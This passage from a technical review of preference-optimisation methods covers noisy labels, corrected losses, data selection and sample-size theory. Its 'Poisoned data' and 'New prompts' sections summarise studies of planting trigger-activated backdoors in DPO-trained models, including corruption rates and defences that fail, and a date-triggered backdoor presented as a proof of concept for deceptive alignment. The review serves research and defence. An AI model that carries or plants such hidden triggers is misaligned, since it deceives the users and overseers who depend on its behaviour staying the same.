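The margin settles at 2.2 with 10% flips and at 0.41 with 40%. Random flips therefore shrink the margin but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. This fits an experiment in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), where flipping 10% or 30% of the labels made a DPO model move away from its reference model more slowly. A large model can also memorise each flipped pair separately, which is worse.

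Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite earlier work suggesting that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Some of that is probably honest disagreement over close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for. But the model has no place for a mistake rate that stays the same however obvious the better response is. (Chen and colleagues use "noisy" in another sense, for the pairs of about equally likely responses that their method singles out.)

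### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, changing the loss can make the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this with a loss called robust DPO, or rDPO. The ordinary loss is $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred. rDPO replaces it with $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$, where the numbers $a$ and $b$ are chosen so that the average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label.

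For a pair whose correct label gives a margin of $m$, that average is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]\,\ell(m)+\big[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\ell(-m)$$

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives the corrected loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a flip rate of 20% and a pair with a true margin of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313 with the correct label and 1.313 with the flipped one, which averages to 0.513. The corrected loss is −0.020 with the correct label and 1.647 with the flipped one. Its average is $0.8\times(-0.020)+0.2\times1.647=0.313$, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

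Practitioners had previously used a "conservative" loss, $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, which softens each label instead. The next table compares the three losses at a true margin of 3 with 20% of labels flipped. A positive number means the loss raises the true margin.

| Loss | Push if label is correct | Push if label is flipped | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.047 | −0.953 | −0.153 |
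| Conservative DPO | −0.153 | −0.753 | −0.273 |
| Corrected DPO (rDPO) | +0.381 | −1.286 | +0.047 |

With perfect labels, the push would be +0.047, and only the corrected loss reproduces this value. Wrong labels already shrink the margin, and the conservative loss shrinks it further.

The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, the corrected loss simplifies to

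$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The corrected loss is the DPO loss plus a constant extra push towards the labelled preference on every pair, including pairs with flipped labels. This push helps only because correct labels outnumber wrong ones and what the model learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs. If the model can memorise a pair in isolation, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows in the label's direction, even when the label is wrong.

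Even when the correction works, noisy labels increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation, and a reference model whose responses vary enough to cover those features.

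### DPO and PPO with the same wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of contrastive tuning and RLHF on the same flipped labels. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. From the pairs with a clear difference in reward, they took 10,000 for training and flipped 40% of the labels. For PPO, they applied the corrected and conservative losses to the reward model.

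| Labels and loss | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The reported spreads are consistent with nearly every review scoring close to 0 or 1. If so, about 12% of the reviews from ordinary DPO were negative, compared with 22% from ordinary PPO.

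This is weak evidence that DPO is more robust to wrong labels than PPO. DPO's average reward varied between 0.72 and 0.93 during the first 1,000 steps of training, so its lead of 0.10 over PPO could depend on when training stopped. The evidence for the correction is stronger, because it helped both methods and rDPO's average reward stayed at 0.99 throughout. However, the task suits the correction, because the labels were flipped at random and positive reviews are easy to tell from negative ones.

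The flip rate in real datasets is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four assumed rates on the HH-RLHF conversations and found that 10% worked best. For Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2% over the SFT model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for the conservative loss. At an assumed rate of 10%, the correction adds 0.125 to every pair's weight, and part of rDPO's gain could come simply from this extra weight.

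### Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that their labels are more likely to be wrong. For $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}\right)$$

and its gradient multiplies each pair's usual DPO gradient by

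$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}}{\frac1N\sum_j e^{-\ell(m_j)/\beta'}}$$

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs, one with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 1.0 because its label is flipped. With $\beta'=0.1$, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair contributes almost nothing. With the default of $\beta'=1$, they are 1.42 and 0.58. As $\beta'$ grows, both weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

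At $\beta'=1$, $e^{-\ell(m)}$ equals $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the label. Dr. DPO therefore maximises the average probability of the labels, whereas DPO maximises their average log-probability. A pair's total weight in Dr. DPO is then proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin moves away from zero in either direction, so a label that contradicts a confident model gets no more weight than one that agrees with it.

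Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the reweighting of the data on which it does worst. Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO this way, but their formula uses the reweighting on which the model does best. This is a sensible way to ignore wrong labels, but it also discounts correct labels to which the model assigns low probability, and these may be the most informative ones. It can also exaggerate how much people agree. If 60% of labellers prefer one response and the data include all their votes, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, while Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$ keeps widening the margin.

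Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with and without extra flipped preference labels. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
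|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO does best in every column, but most of its lead in accuracy exists before any labels are flipped. Flipping labels lowers accuracy by 7.4 points with Dr. DPO, 7.3 with rDPO and 8.4 with DPO. Wu and colleagues take the initial lead as a sign that the original labels already contain mistakes, which is plausible. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rises by five points when 40% of the labels are flipped. Extra mistakes shouldn't make a model better, so chance or some side effect, such as less over-optimisation, probably accounts for part of that figure. The experiments didn't include PPO.

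### When standard losses tolerate mistakes

Im and Li ask how many mistakes the ordinary losses can absorb without any correction. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, and makes these assumptions:

- Each prompt belongs to one of two groups. People prefer one single-token answer for the first group and the opposite answer for the second.
- The model's internal vectors for each group cluster around a direction, and the two directions are far enough apart. A number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are.
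- Labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$. A variant lets close calls flip more often than clear ones.
- Training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of where it began.

The risk is the share of new pairs, drawn from the same distribution, that the trained model fails to rank correctly by implicit reward. With $N$ training examples and vectors of dimension $d$, they prove that, with high probability,

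$$\text{risk}\le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)\quad\text{if}\quad \varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound on the risk. It only determines whether the bound applies, and with enough data the bound applies at any rate below one half. With $d=512$ and $c=1$, the bound is about $10^{-15}$ for $\gamma=1$ but 0.47 for $\gamma=1/8$, which is hardly better than guessing. For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in the analysis of rDPO.

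To test whether this carries over to real models, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements that do or don't express a particular attitude. They chose these over HH-RLHF because their labels are cleaner before any are flipped. They flipped from 0 to 50% of the labels in steps of five points and averaged ten runs for each setting. With all three losses, accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on statements about willingness to make acausal trades, whose two groups lie 18.3 apart in the model's internal space, than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, whose groups lie 5.1 apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets of statements more widely and was more robust to wrong labels, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B separated them less and was less robust.

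Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training, and using a method such as Dr. DPO when it is small. The advice is reasonable for simple judgements like these. It is less clear that it works for long responses, because the theory deals with single-token answers and the experiments measure how well a model ranks responses, not how well it writes them. They leave online reinforcement learning to future work, so their results don't show whether RLHF would tolerate more mistakes or fewer.

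### Poisoned data

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but an attacker can make every corrupted pair push it the same way. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF an attacker would have to corrupt to plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. An attacker who picked pairs at random needed about 4% to 5% of the data, while one who picked them for their influence on training needed only 0.5%, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's responses from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average rating was 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs corrupted,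 chosen for influence, and 3.43 with 4% corrupted at random.

With random pairs, attacks on DPO and PPO both needed to poison about 4% to 5% of the data. The paper's abstract gives 0.5% for DPO, an eighth of the 4% minimum it gives for PPO. That lower figure depends on choosing the most damaging pairs and assumes that the attacker can study a clean version of the model in advance. The PPO figure comes from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, who found that picking pairs with a large gap in reward didn't make their attack more efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is harder to attack because it trains in two stages, first a reward model and then reinforcement learning. That may be right, but nobody in these experiments searched for the most damaging pairs for PPO as they did for DPO.

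Making a model harmful on all prompts, with no trigger, is much harder. Even with chosen pairs, it required corrupting about 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. They also found that more passes over the data and a smaller $\beta$ made backdoors stronger, because both let the model move further from the reference model. Filters that look for unusual training examples, a common defence in image classification, missed most of the corrupted pairs. One filter caught about 60% of the chosen pairs but failed on the random ones.

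Later experiments confirm that corrupting a few per cent of the data is enough, but the effect varies widely between models. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO after corrupting 3% of HH-RLHF to promote a brand or a political topic when a trigger was present. With the trigger, the share of responses containing the target rose by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5 9B and 81.9 points for Qwen 1.5 14B, averaged over four targets. Without it, most models behaved almost normally. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, while the larger of the two Yi models was more resistant than the smaller.

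Fu and colleagues also compared losses. They corrupted HH-RLHF so that the trigger would make Llama 2 7B less helpful or less harmless. The first column below gives the average drop in a reward model's score when the trigger is present. The second gives the change in that score on ordinary prompts, compared with a model trained on clean data.

| Loss | Drop with trigger | Change without trigger |
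|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.96 | 6.50 |
| rDPO | 28.59 | 4.91 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.43 | 4.64 |
| SimPO | 27.56 | 4.34 |
| IPO | 22.69 | 11.61 |

The correction for wrong labels hardly helps against poisoned data that contains a trigger. It assumes that labels are flipped at random and that fewer than half are wrong. Far fewer than half are wrong across the whole dataset, but the trigger appears only in corrupted pairs, so nearly every label is wrong among the prompts that contain it. For those prompts, the correction pushes the model further in the wrong direction.

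IPO resists the backdoor best, perhaps because its squared loss stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed target. But its behaviour on ordinary prompts also changed the most, so the attack still did damage. The comparison covers one model, has no error bars and doesn't include PPO. The only like-for-like result on poisoned data is therefore that DPO and PPO are about equally vulnerable when the attacker picks pairs at random.

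### New prompts

Even a large preference dataset covers a tiny part of what people ask. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so training on some prompts changes the answers to others. Without this effect, a DPO model would answer a new prompt exactly as the reference model does, and every implicit reward for that prompt would be zero.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues examined how far such changes can reach. Every training prompt contained a year. They corrupted the pairs with 2024 or 2025 and left those with 2022 or 2023 clean, then tested Llama 3 8B on years it hadn't seen in training.

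| Year in prompt | In training? | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No | 62.96 |
| 2023 | Yes, clean | 63.18 |
| 2024 | Yes, corrupted | 27.46 |
| 2026 | No | 28.22 |
| 2027 | No | 32.08 |

The model had learned something close to "after 2023" rather than two particular years. When software version numbers replaced years, the effect on Llama's helpfulness was smaller and faded for versions further from the training range, while in Qwen 1.5 14B the effect carried over almost unchanged. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once people are using it. The result supports the narrower claim that DPO taught the model a date-dependent rule present in the data, which the model then extended to new dates. Good behaviour could spread in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

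Once a reward model exists, RLHF can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses, whereas offline DPO needs a labelled pair for each prompt. This advantage depends on how accurate the reward model is on unfamiliar prompts.

The two closest comparisons on the same data don't show whether an implicit reward or a separate reward model works better on new prompts. Ivison and colleagues tested on benchmarks that differed from their preference data, but PPO's small lead over DPO could have come from any of the differences between the two methods. Zhang, Zhou and Cai compared the two kinds of reward directly, but their test prompts resembled the training prompts.

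### Harmful prompts

Some new prompts are written to get around a model's refusals. Using DPO to make a model prefer refusals can backfire through likelihood displacement. An alternative is to use contrastive learning in its original sense, changing the model's internal vectors to separate harmful content from harmless content.

A triplet loss does this with three vectors at a time. The anchor $a$ and the positive $p$ are of the same kind, for example two harmful requests, and the negative $n$ is of the other kind:

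$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\|a-p\|-\|a-n\|+\delta\big)$$

Suppose the two harmful requests are 2.0 apart, the harmless one is 2.5 from the anchor, and the target margin $\delta$ is 1. The loss is then 0.5. Training moves the harmful requests together and the harmless one away until the harmless request is at least 1 farther from the anchor than the other harmful request is. This is meant to place a disguised request near other harmful ones, so that the model can respond to its content whatever the wording.

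Separating the vectors makes a model refuse only if its later layers turn the harmful region into a refusal. Moving the vectors of harmless requests can damage ordinary abilities, so the training needs another term that keeps those vectors close to where they started. The hardest requests are probably those between the two groups, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

This kind of training uses texts labelled as harmful or harmless rather than pairs of responses to the same prompt. So it isn't a direct alternative to DPO or RLHF on the same preference data, and developers could apply it after either one.

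## How much preference data is needed

Preference training has four steps: someone collects prompts, a model writes responses, people or a judge model label the responses, and the model in training processes the resulting pairs. Research on data efficiency tries to reduce the labor and computation these steps require, but reducing them in one step can leave the others unchanged. For instance, training on only the best tenth of a labelled dataset takes much less time, but the whole dataset still has to be labelled first.

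### More from each prompt

UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four scored responses each. DPO training commonly pairs the best response with a randomly chosen one of the other three and discards the remaining two. InfoNCA, from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, uses all four responses and their scores.

Its derivation starts from the earlier picture of one response from the ideal model $\pi^*$ among $K-1$ from the reference model. If response $i$ is the one from the ideal model, the probability of the whole set is

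$$\pi^*(y_i)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)=\frac{\pi^*(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\prod_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)$$

The last product is the same for every $i$, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the $K$ possibilities. By the formula in DPO's derivation, the ratio in front is $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the KL coefficient, and $Z(x)$ cancels too. The probability that response $i$ came from the ideal model is therefore a softmax over the rewards, and these probabilities $q_i$ are the targets for training. The model's own predictions $p_i$ are a softmax over its implicit rewards, and the loss compares the two:

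$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log p_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the target puts all its weight on the best response, and the two-response loss becomes the DPO loss. With a larger $\alpha$, the two-response loss is DPO with a soft label, which is also the form of the DP3O loss.

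Suppose four responses have scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2, and $\alpha=2$. Before training, all the implicit rewards are zero, so each $p_i$ is 0.25. The push on each implicit reward is $q_i-p_i$:

| Score | Soft target | Push, soft targets | Push, hard label | Push, DPO on best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.532 | +0.282 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 0.323 | +0.073 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.119 | −0.131 | −0.25 | 0 |
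| 2 | 0.026 | −0.224 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Soft targets raise the probability of the second response, which is nearly as good as the first, while a hard label lowers it as much as that of the worst response. Soft targets also stop changing the model once the implicit rewards differ by half as much as the scores, so the best response's implicit reward should end up 0.5 above the second's and 3 above the last's.

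To measure the value of extra responses, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, always keeping the best response to each prompt and varying the number of others. They did the same with NCA. MT-Bench scores are out of 100, and AlpacaEval scores are win rates.

| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-Bench | NCA, MT-Bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
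| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 |

The average rises from 81.9 to 83.5. The best response was the same in every run, so this gain came from adding worse responses, whereas CLHA's much larger gain came from adding ChatGPT's responses. But four responses cost twice as much to generate and score as two, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same money would have been better spent on new prompts.

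It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from soft targets. Ordinary DPO can use all four responses by pairing the best with each of the other three. This scored slightly lower than one pair per prompt on MT-Bench (72.2 against 73.4) and slightly higher on AlpacaEval (91.6% against 90.6%). When people compared each model's responses with those of one-pair DPO, the win rate was 58.1% for three-pair DPO, 56.9% for InfoNCA and 59.4% for NCA. Unlike the human judges, GPT-4 favoured InfoNCA over three-pair DPO.

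InfoNCA requires a numerical score for every response, and Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggle to give consistent scores. The method is therefore better suited to data scored by a model than to human labels.

### Better preferred responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the preferred or the rejected response matters more. They took about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank the responses as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the Tülu 3 8B fine-tuned model with DPO on different combinations. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO:

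| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred response added up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9 points. Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were held constant.

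Training on the rejected responses still helps on some benchmarks. Fine-tuning on only the best responses scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as DPO with the best and worst responses. But DPO scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 3.3 higher on IFEval and 5.1 higher on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions).

Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO can't produce responses much better than the preferred ones in its data. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. They prove that the DPO loss is then lowest at

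$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this is $\pi^+$, so the model imitates the preferred responses. With the usual smaller $\beta$, the model can do better than its data under this formula. Suppose 60% of the preferred responses are good, compared with 50% of the reference model's. With $\beta=1$, the trained model writes good responses 60% of the time, but with $\beta=0.1$ it does so 98% of the time. This agrees with the delta learning experiments, in which weak preferred responses improved a stronger model. The quality of the preferred responses did matter in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but their formula doesn't limit the trained model to that quality.

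### Keeping the clearest pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, discard the pairs whose labels are most doubtful. Their method, BeeS, measures the reward margin of every pair in two ways. One uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the other uses the implicit rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two measures were only weakly correlated. BeeS converts each margin into a number between 0 and 1, treats these as probabilities that the label is right, and combines them:

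$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair with margins of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.97, while a pair with margins of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69, so one low margin moves a pair well down the list. Deng and colleagues kept the top 6,000 pairs, or 10% of the dataset. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and responses | Random 10% | BeeS 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
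| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, responses from Llama 3 Instruct | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own responses | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

BeeS beats random selection by at least 4.9 points in every row, so the choice of pairs matters. Its lead over the full dataset is smaller and varies more between models. It is 8.0 points for Mistral 7B Instruct but 0.2 for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct.

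Training on all the pairs may also be a weak baseline. Every run made two passes over its data, so training on the full dataset took ten times as many steps and gave more opportunity for over-optimisation. In a smaller test on Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter model won 36.75% of comparisons after training on everything, 46.5% after training on 2,000 random pairs and 83.25% after training on 2,000 pairs chosen by BeeS. The gain from random pairs suggests that some of BeeS's advantage over the full dataset comes from training less.

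A smaller $\beta$ further reduced the number of pairs needed, because it keeps more weight on pairs the model already separates well. For a pair with a log-ratio margin of 30, the weight $\sigma(-\beta\cdot30)$ is 0.047 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.43 at $\beta=0.01$. With $\beta=0.01$, training on 3,000 selected pairs matched training on the full dataset of about 60,000.

### Choosing prompts before writing responses

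BeeS can score a pair only after both responses exist, so even the pairs it rejects have to be generated. In Deng and colleagues' iterative version, the model answered 20,000 prompts per round and then trained on the best 5,000 pairs. After three rounds, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% when it trained on all 20,000 pairs per round.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this waste in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. Their method, DOTA, works in rounds and has the model answer only the small subset of prompts expected to be most useful. They measure usefulness by the size of the gradient a preference pair would produce, since a large gradient suggests that the model hasn't yet learned the preference. Calculating the gradient itself would take a lot of computation. But the model stays close to its reference model during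 online training, so they estimate the gradient's size from the current model's log-probabilities alone, in one pass. They call this estimate preference perplexity.

DOTA cut total computation by a factor of three on prompts from UltraChat and HH-RLHF, using Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen 3 models. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of quality across 13 tasks. The saving covers both generation and training, but the method still needs a reward model to label the responses.

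A wrong label can also produce a large gradient, so selecting pairs with large gradients tends to pick out mislabelled ones. BeeS discards many such pairs.

### Confident errors in mathematics

Wrong labels are less of a problem in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, therefore look for pairs that the model currently gets badly wrong. They train with the NCA loss, which treats each response as a separate classification. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct classification, their method, SAGE, scores the response by

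$$\frac{g^2}{c}=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)},\qquad g=1-p,\quad c=p(1-p)$$

Here $g$ is the size of the gradient and $c$ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. SAGE adds up the scores of a pair's two responses and divides by their combined length. It rescores candidate pairs during training because the most useful pairs change as the model learns.

The best results came from keeping 40% to 60% of the candidates in a set of 4,134 pairs. These are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

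| Model | Random pairs, same number | All pairs | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.4 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.0 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |

Five repeated runs on the smallest model gave 37.3 for SAGE and 36.1 for all pairs, so SAGE's gain there is probably real. The largest gain, for the 7-billion-parameter model, is less certain because about three quarters of it comes from two competitions with only 70 problems in total.

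Wu and colleagues attribute SAGE's gain to avoiding pairs with high curvature, but this explanation is doubtful. Their score simplifies to $(1-p)/p$, which always rises as $p$ falls, so for a single response, dividing by the curvature gives the same ranking as the gradient alone. The simpler rule of choosing the pairs with the highest current loss averaged 36.3 on the smallest model. SAGE's lead over this rule more likely comes from the division by length, the way it combines the two responses, or chance.

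SAGE also saves little time, because scoring the candidates takes about as long as the training it skips. Before that, DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, has to grade the difficulty of every pair.

### Keeping a model's other abilities

Preference training can damage abilities that the data don't cover, which researchers call the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, select pairs to limit this damage. Their method, BALIGN, favours pairs that meet three conditions:

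- The reference model gives the two responses similar average log-probabilities per token.
- The responses are similar in length.
- The prompt and preferred response share little vocabulary with a collection of general tasks, such as coding and mathematics.

To test the first condition, Kim and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into fifths by how balanced the log-probabilities were. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the most balanced fifth lowered its average score on five general benchmarks by 0.08 points, while training on the least balanced fifth lowered it by 3.48 points.

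They then combined the three conditions and kept 5% of the pairs. This table gives the results for Llama on the harmlessness data. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher log-probability.

| Training data | General benchmarks | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 45.3 |
| All pairs | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| Random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3 |
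| BALIGN's 5% | 75.9 | 56.1 |

Random selection preserved the model's general abilities nearly as well as BALIGN did, so here they were preserved mainly because the model trained on less data. BALIGN learned the preferences better from the same number of pairs, but preference accuracy doesn't measure how well the model writes.

BALIGN takes little compute to run, since it needs only one pass of the reference model over the data. Kim and colleagues chose its three settings by searching for the best values on held-out data for each model, which takes more compute.

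### What theory says about sample size

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a bound on how well DPO predicts preferences after training on $n$ pairs. Their main assumptions are:

- The pairs are independent, and both responses in a pair come from the same distribution.
- No preference is unanimous, and the order in which people see two responses doesn't matter.
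- The ideal score changes smoothly with the prompt and response, and it stays between $-B$ and $B$.
- The model's score comes from a standard neural network with its output limited to the same range, and training finds the lowest possible loss on the data.

The excess loss is the gap between the trained model's average loss on new pairs and the lowest loss any predictor could reach. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no more than

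$$E_{\text{network}}+\frac{1}{24}\,I+8R_n+2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the error from the network's limited size. The third, $R_n$, measures how easily the network can fit random labels. It tends to shrink with more data but grow with a larger network. The last term accounts for the chance that the sampled pairs are unrepresentative, and it halves each time the number of pairs quadruples.

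The second term, $I$, measures how far people's preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The order is consistent, but the first two comparisons each have log-odds of about 1, which Bradley-Terry adds to get 2, or 88%, for A over C. No set of scores can fit all three percentages. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Wills and colleagues prove that this mismatch leaves an error that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. A Bradley-Terry reward model in RLHF has the same limitation because it also predicts preferences from differences in scores.

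The bound is much too loose for developers to use in deciding how many pairs to collect. With $B=1$, 95% confidence, and the first three terms set to zero, the last term is 0.058 for 10,000 pairs. Wills and colleagues also show how to turn excess loss into a guarantee about accuracy, which in this case is only that the model's accuracy in predicting preferences is within 34 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would take about 21 million pairs. Even perfect accuracy in predicting preferences wouldn't rule out likelihood displacement.

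*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares DPO with RLHF in a simplified setting where the reward and, apart from normalisation, the language model's log-probabilities are each linear in a fixed set of features. It first bounds how far each method falls short of the best model when both solve their optimisation problems exactly. The comparison depends on the number of pairs, the strength of the KL penalty, and the number of features in the reward and in the language model. Linear models with more unknowns usually take more data to estimate, so RLHF should need fewer labels when the reward has fewer features than the language model. Real networks aren't linear, but Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that an explicit reward model learned preferences better than DPO did from the same pairs, which is consistent with this prediction.

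### The missing comparison with RLHF

The most direct test of data efficiency would be to train models with a contrastive loss and with RLHF on increasing numbers of the same human-labelled pairs, tune both methods at each size, and plot the quality of the models' responses. None of these studies did this. Deng and colleagues plotted quality against the number of pairs, but only for DPO. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO and PPO on the same pairs, but compared them across different datasets rather than at different sizes of one dataset. These experiments therefore don't test the claim that contrastive training needs less preference data than RLHF.

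Such a test would also have to define "the same data", because RLHF can add unlabelled prompts and new responses. With the same number of labels, RLHF might produce the better model but use far more computation.
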